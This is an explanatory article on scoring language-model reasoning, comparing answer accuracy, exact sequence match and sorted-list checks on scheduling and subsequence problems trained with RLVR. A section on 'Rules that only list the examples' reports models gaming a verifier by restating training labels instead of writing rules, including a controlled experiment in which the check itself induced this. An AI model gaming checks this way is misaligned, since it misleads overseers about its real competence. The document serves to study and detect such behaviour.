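# Answer accuracy, sequence match and order measures as separate tests of a language model's reasoning

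## Two test problems whose answer, sequence and sorting can each be checked

A large language model answers a question by producing text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. When a question takes several steps, the model usually writes out those steps before giving its answer. The text before the answer is called the reasoning chain, or chain of thought. Researchers often score only the answer, because a program can easily compare a number with the known solution, while marking free-form working is slow and open to dispute. This outcome-only check gives the same mark to responses with sound and faulty working if both end on the right number.

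If a problem's answer is the length of a list, a program can check the list as well as its length, and if the usual method starts by sorting the items, the program can check the sorting too. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained a language model on two problems chosen because they allow these checks, and found that the scores for the different parts of a response diverged.

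### Sampling and reward

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the software picks one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are picked, because the software divides the model's raw scores by it before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. At 1 the model's own probabilities apply unchanged, and above 1 unlikely tokens come up more often. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a temperature of 1 for most of the training that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, and lowered it to 0.7 in a late stage because higher values led to incoherent text. At any of these settings, a model asked the same question many times will give different responses, some of which may be right and others wrong.

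Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses that variation. The model samples responses, a program checks each one and returns a reward, and the training algorithm makes responses like the rewarded ones more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under this name. It adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network, the reward model, learns from preference judgments to score responses. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the function compared the final number in the response with the stored answer, so the working before that number did not affect the reward.

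*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) calls RLVR a standard part of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They trained the model using a short prompt template with instructions to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. They rewarded it for using the tags and for a correct final answer, regardless of the content of the reasoning. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

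Guo and colleagues left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. They also had a practical reason. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in large-scale training, models learned to exploit neural reward models, including those that grade individual steps. These are good reasons to reward the outcome, but they don't make it a good measure of the working. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

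The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and behind the experiments of Alam and Rastogi, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each response an "advantage", its reward measured against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

With a reward of 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, if two responses out of eight are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. With an outcome-only reward, every token in a response receives the same advantage. An update that makes a right number more probable therefore also makes any wrong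 steps before it in the same response more probable.

### Activity scheduling

The first problem is a textbook exercise. Several activities need the same room, each with a fixed start and finish time, and the task is to choose as many as possible without overlap. An activity that ends at 10:00 does not overlap with one that starts at 10:00.

A greedy method, which takes the best-looking option at each step and never goes back, always finds a largest set. It sorts the activities by finish time, goes down the list, and takes each activity that starts no earlier than the last chosen one finished. This works because the activity that finishes earliest of all can replace the first activity in any largest schedule. It finishes no later than the one it replaces, so it can't overlap anything that follows, and the schedule stays the same size. The same swap works for the second place, and so on. Sorting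 by start time wouldn't always work, because an activity that starts first and lasts all day would shut out everything else.

Alam and Rastogi give an example with five activities. The model receives them in order of ID number, 1 to 5. Below, they are sorted by finish time, with the greedy method's decision on each.

| ID | Start | Finish | Last chosen finish | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 04:48 | 06:14 | none | take |
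| 1 | 06:09 | 07:24 | 06:14 | skip |
| 2 | 07:13 | 08:23 | 06:14 | take |
| 3 | 07:29 | 09:28 | 08:23 | skip |
| 4 | 08:24 | 10:18 | 08:23 | take |

Activity 1 misses out by five minutes, and activity 4 gets in by one. A program can compare three parts of a response with this solution:

- the number of activities, 3;
- the schedule, 5, 2, 4;
- the sorted list, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4.

Answer accuracy is the share of responses with the right number. Exact sequence match scores the schedule, and exact sorting scores the sorted list.

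The prompt asks for only two of these parts. The response must end with one line that lists the chosen IDs in order of finish and another that gives their number. Any sorted list appears in the free text of the reasoning chain, where a program has to find it before marking it. Alam and Rastogi noticed that responses often opened with such a list even when the prompt hadn't asked for sorting. Half of their prompts included a hint to sort by end time and then pick greedily, but the hint made no significant difference to the results.

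It is also possible to find the schedule without sorting. Five activities have only 32 possible subsets, and a patient person could find the best one by looking through them. So when a model gives a correct schedule with a badly sorted list, we can't tell how it found the schedule, but it probably didn't do so by faithfully applying the sort-and-pick method to that list.

### The longest increasing subsequence

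The second problem is to remove as few integers as possible from a list so that the rest, in their original order, strictly increase. The paper's example has the values 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606 in rows 1 to 5. The longest increasing subsequence is 335, 452, 606, so the correct response lists rows 3, 4 and 5 and gives its length, 3.

Picking greedily from the left fails at once here: it takes 797 and finds nothing larger. The standard solution is dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem, stores the results and builds the larger ones from them. For each row $i$ with value $a_i$, let $\ell_i$ be the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends in that row. Then

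$$\ell_i = 1 + \max\{\ell_j : j < i,\ a_j < a_i\},$$

with $\ell_i = 1$ if no earlier value is smaller. In the example the first three rows each get 1, since every value is below the ones before it. Row 4 can extend row 3 and gets 2. Row 5 could extend row 2 or row 3 for a length of 2, but extending row 4 gives 3. The largest entry is the answer, and a record of which row each entry extended leads back to the sequence itself.

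A response to this problem has two parts to check, the number and the sequence, because the solver doesn't write out a sorted list in this method. Only activity scheduling also has a sorted list to check.

### Keeping only instances with one best solution

Alam and Rastogi mark a schedule by comparing its listed IDs with a stored solution, position by position. This is fair only if no other solution is equally good. A program could instead test whether the schedule has no overlaps and is as large as possible.

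Removing activity 4 from their own example shows the problem. At most two of the remaining four activities fit together, and three pairs do: 5 and 2, 5 and 3, or 1 and 3. The correct number is 2 for any of these pairs. But if the stored solution is 5, 2, a response that lists 1, 3 would solve the problem and still fail the sequence check. The score would then not distinguish wrong schedules from correct ones that differ from the key.

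The generator avoids this by accepting an instance only if it has a unique optimum, meaning exactly one best sequence. For activity scheduling, it draws start times at random from a nine-hour window and durations from 10 to 120 minutes. It then counts the best schedules with another dynamic program, which takes the activities in order of finish time and compares two options for each. Including the activity gives one more than the best size among the activities that finish before it starts, and leaving it out gives the best size so far. The program keeps the larger size and that option's count of best schedules. If the options tie, it adds their counts. The counts for the five activities are as follows.

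| Activities considered, up to | Size if included | Size if left out | Best size | Number of best schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The row for activity 3 shows the three equally good pairs just described. Activity 4 fits only after the schedule 5, 2, so the final count is 1 and the generator accepts the instance. As a safeguard, the generator also runs the greedy method and rejects the instance if the result differs. For the longest increasing subsequence, it draws values from 1 to 1,000, counts how many subsequences of maximum length end in each row, and keeps the instance if the total is one and the subsequence has at least two members.

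The members of a single best set could be listed in several orders, so the prompt also specifies the order. Activities are sorted by finish time and the subsequence by row. If two activities finish at the same time, the one with the smaller ID comes first. This tie-break never affects a correct schedule, because two activities that finish together must overlap, but it can affect the sorted list.

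The filter removes every instance with more than one best solution. Randomly drawn instances can easily have several, so the remaining test set may not be typical. Even when the optimum is unique, a model can reach the right sequence by an unintended method or by luck, although a lucky guess is much less likely to get a whole sequence right than a small number.

### The training and the test

Alam and Rastogi generated 2,000 instances of each problem, each containing 5 to 16 items. They split the instances by length, so the test lists had lengths that did not occur in training, and a model could not do well by recalling a training instance. The test sets held 462 instances of activity scheduling and 428 of the subsequence problem, and the rest were used for training.

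The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with about seven billion parameters. Training ran for 120 updates. Each update used 256 prompts with eight sampled responses to each, so a full run produced roughly 246,000 responses. Responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long, except in one run on the subsequence problem that allowed 7,680. Separate runs used different rewards, some for the number and some for the sequence or the sorted list, and the resulting models were compared with the original one.

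For the test, 256 responses to each instance were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, using only the most likely tokens that make up 95% of the probability. This many samples are enough to measure how often a model is right and how consistently it gives the same result, as well as whether it is ever right, which is what the common measure pass@k records.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dates from 2024 and was small even then, so its scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do with a list of sixteen activities. The authors warn that their conclusions may not apply to other tasks, model families or sizes. They repeated part of the comparison on another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored higher overall but showed much the same differences between the trained and untrained versions. The study is more useful as evidence about measurement, because the same responses provide both the number and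 the sequence, each with a known correct value, and for activity scheduling often the sorted list as well.

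## Answer accuracy: how a right number can come from a wrong method

Answer accuracy is the share of responses whose final number is right. Both test problems require finding a whole sequence, but the number gives only its length. A list of 16 rows has 65,535 non-empty subsets but only 16 possible lengths, and 4,368 subsets have length 5. If the correct number is 5, a model that answers "5" could have found any of those 4,368 subsets, or none.

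Some lengths are also much more common than others. Five different values can be arranged in 120 orders. The longest increasing subsequence has three members in 61 of those orders, two in 41 and four in 16. A guesser who always answered "3" without looking at the list would be right on about 51% of randomly ordered five-row lists. The filter for a unique optimum changes these shares, but only a few lengths remain likely. To get the sequence right as well, the guesser would have to pick the right three rows from ten possible combinations.

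### Splitting accuracy by the soundness of the working

Call a reasoning chain sound if its steps are valid and lead to the answer. Let $p$ be the share of responses with a sound chain, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer after a sound chain, and $\beta$ the chance of a right answer after an unsound one. Then

$$\text{answer accuracy} = p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta.$$

$\alpha$ is usually close to 1, though a model can find the right schedule and then miscount it. $\beta$ depends on the problem and on what the model does when it isn't reasoning soundly. For the person who always writes "3", $p$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 0.51. Blind guessing contributes to $\beta$, as do rules of thumb that work on most lists and pairs of errors that cancel out.

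Suppose that 20% of a model's chains are sound, with $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.25$. Its accuracy is $0.19 + 0.20 = 0.39$. If training then raises $\beta$ to 0.65 and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to $0.19 + 0.52 = 0.71$, but still only 20% of the chains are sound. The table compares this with two other changes that lead to the same accuracy.

| | $p$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Accuracy | Right answers with a sound chain |
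|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 49% |
| Better shortcuts | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 27% |
| Better reasoning | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 88% |
| Better shortcuts, worse reasoning | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 13% |

Someone who saw only the accuracies, 0.39 and 0.71, couldn't tell which of the three changes had happened. Accuracy is a good estimate of $p$ only when $\alpha$ is near 1 and $\beta$ is near 0. A $\beta$ near 0 means that the model almost never reaches the right answer without sound working.

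A high $\beta$ also weakens the incentive for sound reasoning during training. With an outcome-only reward, a sound chain is rewarded more than an unsound one, on average, only by as much as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. In the example, better shortcuts shrink this difference from 0.70 to 0.30.

### Predicting the model's number from the list

Alam and Rastogi looked for such shortcuts on the increasing-subsequence problem. They tested whether simple features of a list were enough to predict the number, right or wrong, that a language model would write for it. Their predictor was a random forest, which averaged the outputs of 800 decision trees.

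The features came only from the values in the list. Some were very simple, such as the number of rows, the range of the values and the share of neighbouring pairs that rise. Others described longer patterns, such as the longest unbroken rise or the number of record highs. A third set were rough attempts to solve the problem, including greedy methods and a search that keeps only the two or three most promising partial solutions at each row.

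Alam and Rastogi fitted the forest on about three quarters of the lists and tested it on the rest, keeping all responses to one list on the same side of the split. They measured the fit by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the number in a response, $\hat{y}_i$ the forest's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average number. A perfect prediction gives 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0.

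| Model | $R^2$ | Average size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.002 | 2.745 |
| Trained on the number | 0.741 | 0.269 |
| Trained on the exact sequence | 0.781 | 0.289 |
| Trained on the sequence, with credit for a correct beginning | 0.841 | 0.227 |
| Trained on the number, with a small bonus for format | 0.867 | 0.209 |

After training, the features predicted the model's number well. Alam and Rastogi suggest that RLVR amplified systematic heuristics that fit the task's structure, which raised answer accuracy without necessarily improving reasoning.

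The regression is weak evidence for that. The correct length is also a function of the list, so a perfect solver's answers would be predictable too, especially from features that are themselves approximate solutions. On a list of at most 16 rows, a search that keeps three partial solutions will often find the true length.

Some less obvious features also carry information about the answer. Patience sorting, a fast method for this problem, keeps a row of values called tails, and the final number of tails equals the length of the longest increasing subsequence. Alam and Rastogi left that number out, but they included the standard deviation of the tails and their slope, the average step from one tail to the next. If $L$ tails are evenly spaced with slope $m$, their standard deviation is $m\sqrt{(L^2-1)/12}$, so the two features together determine $L$. Real tails are unevenly spaced, and the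 forest could recover the length only roughly, but that may be enough for a good fit.

Alam and Rastogi do not report a baseline in which the same regression predicts the true lengths. If the forest predicted the true lengths about as well as it predicted the trained models' numbers, the fit would not be evidence of a shortcut. If the models' numbers were much more predictable than the true lengths, a simpler rule would be a plausible explanation.

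A sharper test would use lists on which a heuristic and the correct method disagree. On the five-row example that starts with 797, picking greedily from the left gives a length of 1, but the correct length is 3. If a trained model mostly wrote the greedy answer on such lists, that would be good evidence that it used the greedy rule or something close to it.

The starting $R^2$ of −0.002 is also a problem because the regression pools many responses to each list. Those responses all share the same features, so the features can't predict how they differ. Before training, the forest missed by 2.7 on average, which is a lot for numbers this small and suggests widely scattered responses. Training made the numbers more consistent, which raises $R^2$ whether the method behind them is good or bad. The forest fitted the model trained on exact sequences only slightly better than the one trained on the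 number alone, even though the sequence-trained model found the right sequence much more often.

The model trained on the number alone stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave only short final answers. A right answer with no written steps counts under $\beta$ because it has no sound chain of reasoning, although the network may have computed something useful internally. The small format bonus kept responses long, and nearly all contained Python code, up from 35.1% before training. But the model didn't work through the code to get its answer.

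### Rules that only list the examples

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) could tell when an individual response used a wrong method. They used a benchmark in which a model reads descriptions of several trains and whether each goes east or west, then must write a short logical rule that captures the pattern. In their simplest illustration, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

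The same rule can be written in many ways, so comparing a response with a stored solution wouldn't work. The usual check applies the rule to the trains and tests whether every train gets the correct label. But a response that only repeats the given labels, by stating "train0 goes east", also passes because it labels both trains correctly, even though it contains no rule.

To catch this, Helff and colleagues introduced isomorphic perturbation testing, which checks the model's existing response again on a copy of the task with new names for all trains and cars. Colours, lengths and other attributes stay the same, so the two versions are logically identical. If train0 becomes t1, the red-car rule still puts t1 in the eastbound group, but the statement about train0 fails because no train has that name any more. A response counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed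 one.

The benchmark had 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers, and every model gave one response per task. The table shows the counts, along with results for the hardest tier. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, so Helff and colleagues presumed the training entries for them.

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Shortcuts in all 1,000 tasks | Hardest tier: solved with a rule | Hardest tier: passed by shortcut |
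|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumably | 4 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | presumably | 83 | 44% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | presumably | 32 | 23% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | presumably | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | presumably | 368 | 3% | 73.6% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 13 | 2% | 2.8% |
| OLMo-3 32B | yes | 0 | 2% | 0% |
| OLMo-3 7B | yes | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Three Ministral-3 models | no | 0 | 2–7% | 0% |
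| GPT-5 (chat), GPT-4.5 and three GPT-4 models | presumably not | 0 | 0–14% | 0% |

On the hardest tier, the usual check would pass about 77% of GPT-5 Nano's responses and about 50% of GPT-5's. By that score GPT-5 Nano looks much better, although it found a real rule for only 3% of the tasks.

Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR, because none of the others produced any. The counts support a narrower claim, since two of the three OLMo models also produced none, and GPT-5 Nano alone accounts for 368 of the 500 shortcuts. The Ministral models also had fewer chances to pass by any method, because only about half of their responses were valid logical statements. Comparing OLMo-3 32B with OLMo-3.1 32B is more informative, because the newer model had the same kind of training for longer. The count rose from 0 in the older model to 13 in the newer one,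 which is still small out of 1,000.

GPT-5 Mini took no shortcuts at its low effort setting, but took more as it used more tokens per task. It also solved more tasks properly at the higher settings, so extra reasoning raised both $p$ and $\beta$.

Some shortcuts were written as rules. In one response, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has any car from a list of individually named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that this may reflect pressure to conceal the exploit. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a rule, so GPT-5 wrote its list as one.

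A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives the strongest evidence that the check itself can cause the behaviour. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the usual check and the other with the renamed version, and kept the runs otherwise the same. In the first run, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250, after which the score on the usual check kept rising while the score on the renamed check levelled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, on a reward with a maximum of 10. In the second run the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had one run per check, on one small model and one type of task, but the difference was large and appeared only where listing the labels earned a reward.

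Renaming removes only shortcuts that depend on names. A response could still describe each eastbound train by its combination of colours and lengths, which would amount to the same list and pass both checks. Catching this would require testing the rule on new trains.

### Inequality problems graded step by step

In ordinary mathematics, you usually can't test a whole argument by renaming its objects, so Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, used other language models to grade the working. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 olympiad-level test problems written by International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. In 96 of them, the task is to find the best constant in an inequality, and in the other 104 it is to choose the correct relation between two expressions.

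One judge checks the final answer. The other four check for conclusions drawn from a few special cases, missing logical steps, unjustified rounding and arithmetic errors. Overall accuracy is the share of solutions that pass all five, so it estimates $p\alpha$, the share of responses that are both sound and right. Subtracting it from answer accuracy gives an estimate of $(1-p)\beta$, the share that are right but unsound. The step judges mostly agreed with human markers on a development set, though they made some errors.

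An example from the training problems shows how a wrong method can work. It concerns a sum of three square roots, each of the form

$$\sqrt{x^2+(1-y)^2},$$

where the pair $(x, y)$ is first $(a, b)$, then $(b, c)$ and finally $(c, a)$. The task is to find the largest constant that this sum never falls below, for any real numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$.

Someone could assume that the minimum occurs when all three numbers are equal. The sum then becomes $3\sqrt{t^2+(1-t)^2}$, which is smallest at $t=\tfrac12$ and gives the correct answer, $3\sqrt2/2$. But this calculation only shows that the constant can't be any larger. It doesn't rule out a smaller sum when the numbers differ. The stored solution covers every case by using a general theorem, Minkowski's inequality.

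A blind guess has almost no chance of hitting $3\sqrt2/2$, but an unsound method can easily produce it. The average scores across the models in the main comparison are consistent with this, because the gap between answer accuracy and overall accuracy was larger on the constant problems, which are harder to guess. Answer accuracy was 47.4% and overall accuracy was 4.5% on those problems, compared with 39.0% and 5.5% on the relation problems, where always choosing the most frequent option scores 26%.

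Across all problems, average answer accuracy was 43.0% and overall accuracy was 5.0%. The gap depends heavily on the task and on how strictly the working is graded. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Nguyen and colleagues found a gap of only about 16 points between right answers and right reasoning chains.

Sheng and colleagues limited most reasoning models to 10,000 tokens, which was too few for some of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 7.0% of problems correctly at that limit and 68.0% at 30,000. The IneqMath leaderboard includes runs with higher limits and models released up to August 2025.

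| Model and token limit | Answer accuracy | Overall accuracy | Right answers with approved working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 30,000 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 71% |
| o3-pro, 40,000 | 68.5% | 46.0% | 67% |
| o3, 40,000 | 72.0% | 37.0% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 30,000 | 73.0% | 15.5% | 21% |
| Grok 4, 40,000 | 76.0% | 8.0% | 11% |
| o1, 40,000 | 68.0% | 7.5% | 11% |
| Grok 3 mini, 10,000 | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |

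These seven models are within ten points of each other on answer accuracy, but their overall accuracy ranges from 6% to 47%. Grok 4 has the highest answer accuracy on the whole leaderboard but one of the lower overall scores in this group.

A single model's answer accuracy can also change without a matching change in its overall accuracy. When the token limit rose from 10,000 to 40,000, o1's answer accuracy rose from 62.5% to 68.0%, but its overall accuracy fell from 8.0% to 7.5%. o3 improved on both, from 37.0% to 72.0% on answers and from 21.0% to 37.0% overall. The IneqMath project page also reports that three worked examples in the prompt lowered o1's answer accuracy from 62.5% to 53.0%. Its overall accuracy stayed at 8.0%, so the drop was entirely in right answers with faulty working.

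"Faulty" includes several kinds of failure here. On average, 85.0% of solutions failed the check for missing logical steps and 59.7% relied on special cases, while only 6.8% contained an arithmetic error. A missing step may be a gap in the reasoning or just a step the model took but didn't write down. OpenAI doesn't release o1's full reasoning chain, for example, so the judges could grade only the solution it presented.

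Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, provide some evidence that presentation affects scores. They gave models 382 competition problems and counted a solution as correct only if its answer was right and a judge model found the justification complete. When they strongly pushed the models to be brief, the median score fell by 10.9 points, and they found the models skipping important steps or asserting them without proof. Some of the IneqMath gap could therefore reflect how much the models wrote. Brevity explains less of the failures on special cases, where the written argument relies on an invalid generalisation.

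Petrov and colleagues also tested newer models. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4%, GPT-5.4 86.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60.7%. These scores combine answer and justification, so they give only an upper limit on the gap. If the judge's decisions were correct, at most 6.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions had a right answer with incomplete working. The limit for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 39.3%, so its gap could be large or zero.

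## Exact sequence match: when the number is right and the list is wrong

A program can compare a listed schedule with the correct one directly, so scoring it takes neither a judge model nor a full written argument. Exact sequence match is 1 if the listed items equal the correct sequence in every position, and 0 otherwise. For a response with the list $\hat s$ and a correct sequence $s^*$ of $L$ items,

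$$\text{exact match} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\hat s| = L \text{ and } \hat s_i = s^*_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, L,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The program reads $\hat s$ from the line of IDs at the end of the response. If it finds no readable list there, the score is 0. The number the response gives does not affect this score.

### Four nearby checks

Four other checks are easy to confuse with exact match. A list is *feasible* if its activities don't overlap, even if a larger schedule exists. It passes *set match* if it contains the right activities and no others, in any order. *Agreement* compares the response's number with the length of its own list, whether or not either is correct. *Sequence consistency* is how reliably the model gives the correct sequence when it answers the same question many times. Alam and Rastogi measured it with a majority vote, which succeeds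 on an instance if the most frequent list is the correct one.

The table applies the single-response checks to some invented responses to the five-activity instance, whose solution is 5, 2, 4.

| List | Number | Number right | Exact match | Feasible | Set match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 4 | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5, 1, 4 | 3 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 4, 2, 5 | 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
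| 5, 2, 4 | 4 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5, 2 | 3 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 1, 3 | 2 | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The list 5, 1, 4 double-books the room for five minutes, because activity 1 starts at 06:09 and activity 5 ends at 06:14. The list 4, 2, 5 is the best schedule in reverse, and it fails only because the prompt asked for order of finish. A response that lists 5, 2, 4 but gives the count as 4 has the right schedule and the wrong number. Checking only the number would fail that response and pass the double-booked one.

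Only one set of activities is optimal, so a feasible list of different activities with the right length must be that set. A response with the right number and the wrong set must therefore contain an overlap, a repeated activity, or a number that doesn't match its own list. An overlap may be a slip in an attempt to solve the problem, but a mismatch suggests that the number didn't come from the list at all. Alam and Rastogi scored the number and the exact sequence, which is not enough to tell how often each fault occurred.

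Feasibility matters more when the best solution is hard to find. In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) gave six models 200 planning tasks of ten types, such as vehicle routing and staff scheduling, without a solver. GPT-5.2-pro did best, with feasible plans for 65.0% of the tasks. Its plans were both feasible and within 0.1% of the best possible cost or profit for only 30.5% of the tasks, so more than half of its feasible plans were not that close to the best. On facility location, which involves choosing which sites to open and which customers each will serve, all 20 of its plans were feasible and none was optimal. The checking program recalculated each plan's cost or profit and ignored the model's reported figure, so a miscount like the one in the table would not have affected the score.

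A model's reasoning can agree with its answers less often as its accuracy improves. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports this for multiple-choice questions about video and illustrated mathematics. Outcome-only training with GRPO raised answer accuracy, but the reasoning chain matched the chosen option less often.

Repeating the same list isn't enough to score well on sequence consistency. A model that wrote 5, 1, 4 in every sample would agree with itself perfectly and score 0. Self-agreement on one repeated prompt also doesn't reliably predict self-agreement across different versions of it. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GRPO raised a model's self-agreement on repeated prompts from 64.8% to 93.7%, but raised its self-agreement across different presentations of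 the same problem only from 57.3% to 73.3%. GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap with reasoning turned off (90.3% against 79.2%), but at medium reasoning effort the two rates were almost equal (98.8% and 98.4%).

### Training on the number alone

Alam and Rastogi trained one model on activity scheduling, rewarding only the number, then scored both the number and the sequence in 256 responses to each test instance. Pass@256 is the share of instances with at least one correct response.

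| Activity scheduling | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, number | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Majority vote, sequence | 0.004 | 0.34 |
| Pass@256, number | about 1 | slightly lower |
| Pass@256, sequence | 0.14 | 0.64 |

With 462 test instances, a score of 0.004 means the most frequent list was correct on about two of them. After training it was correct on about 157, a substantial improvement in something the reward never measured, and one that guessing the number can't explain. Alam and Rastogi conclude that reasoning improved on this problem. They may be right, but the sorted lists the model wrote before its schedules were almost always wrong, so it is unclear how it found the correct schedules.

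Scoring only the number still overstates performance. The vote produced the right number on 68% of instances and the right list on 34%, so on at least 34% of instances the most frequent number was right and the most frequent list was wrong. The number and the list are voted on separately, so the winners may come from different responses. A list can also win with a small share of the samples if the rest are split among many different lists, so 34% is not the share of responses with a correct schedule.

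On the increasing-subsequence problem, the same reward improved the majority vote on numbers, but sequence scores were lower than the untrained model's. Alam and Rastogi give majority-vote scores of 0.58 for numbers and about 0.08 for sequences as the baseline for a later comparison. They don't say which model produced these scores, but the corresponding scores for scheduling, 0.68 and 0.34, come from the model trained on the number, so these probably do too. If so, on at least half of the 428 test lists the winning number was right and the winning sequence was wrong.

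In this run, the written reasoning disappeared. As the responses shrank, the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell sharply. Its pass@k and majority-vote scores for the number became nearly equal because the model gave much the same number each time it answered a given problem. When the majority vote was wrong, the other samples rarely contained the right number.

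### The format bonus

To keep the reasoning, Alam and Rastogi trained another model with a reward of 0.9 for the right number and 0.1 for the required format, which included a marked-off section for reasoning. Even this small format reward can have a large effect, because GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group. If all eight responses in a group have the wrong number and four have the right format, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if four had been right and four wrong under the original reward. If all eight have the right format, the format reward is the same for each and does not affect the advantages. The format reward can therefore preserve the format without giving any credit for what the reasoning contains.

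The bonus preserved long responses, with their unexecuted Python code, and kept entropy higher. But sequence scores stayed low, and the two models reached similar scores on both numbers and sequences. Alam and Rastogi suggest that the models relied on comparable heuristics expressed in different styles. With many samples, the model with the bonus found the right number on fewer instances than the untrained model.

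The bonus run also had the higher limit of 7,680 tokens, which could account for part of the extra length. The model trained only on the number got no reward for the line of IDs, so it could have stopped writing it, and a missing list scores 0. But the sequence scores also stayed low with a bonus for proper format, so missing lists are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A format reward may not always preserve length, either. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar collapse in a model that answers questions about sound recordings, even though the model's outcome reward included a format term. That term checked only that the reasoning and answer sections were present, so a nearly empty section would pass.

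Alam and Rastogi repeated the test on both problems with Llama-3.1-8B, with the reward based on the number alone, and found much the same differences. They link the unexecuted Python code to earlier findings that RLVR can amplify spurious signals in the Qwen family, but the split between numbers and sequences does not seem specific to Qwen, at least among small models.

### Why the lists improved on only one problem

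Alam and Rastogi did not test why the two problems came out differently, so what follows is conjecture.

The usual method for scheduling produces the list first and then counts it, so a reward for the right number also favours the right list. For increasing subsequences, the dynamic program finds the best length at each row, and recovering the rows requires tracing back through the stored links afterwards. A model could learn to estimate the length without identifying the rows. If such estimates are often right, rewarding the right length does little to favour full solutions over estimates.

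The dynamic program also takes more work than the greedy method. After sorting, the greedy method makes one decision per activity, or at most 16. The dynamic program compares each row with every earlier one, or 120 pairs for 16 rows. Writing that out may not fit in 2,048 tokens, and a response that runs out of space before its closing lines gets no reward. Short guesses would then have an advantage from the start. But the run with 7,680 tokens didn't produce better sequences, so the limit can't be the only cause. A run with the higher limit and no format bonus would help separate the effects of the limit and the bonus.

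It is less likely that the model had no correct subsequences to learn from. The untrained model scored higher on sequences than either of these trained models, so its samples included some correct lists. The problem was also not too hard for a model of this size, because rewarding the sequence directly raised the sequence scores considerably.

### Small errors in long lists

Part of the gap between the number and the list comes from how strict exact match is. If each of $L$ items is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, the whole list is right with probability

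$$P(\text{exact match}) = q^L.$$

| Chance that each item is right | List of 5 | List of 10 | List of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

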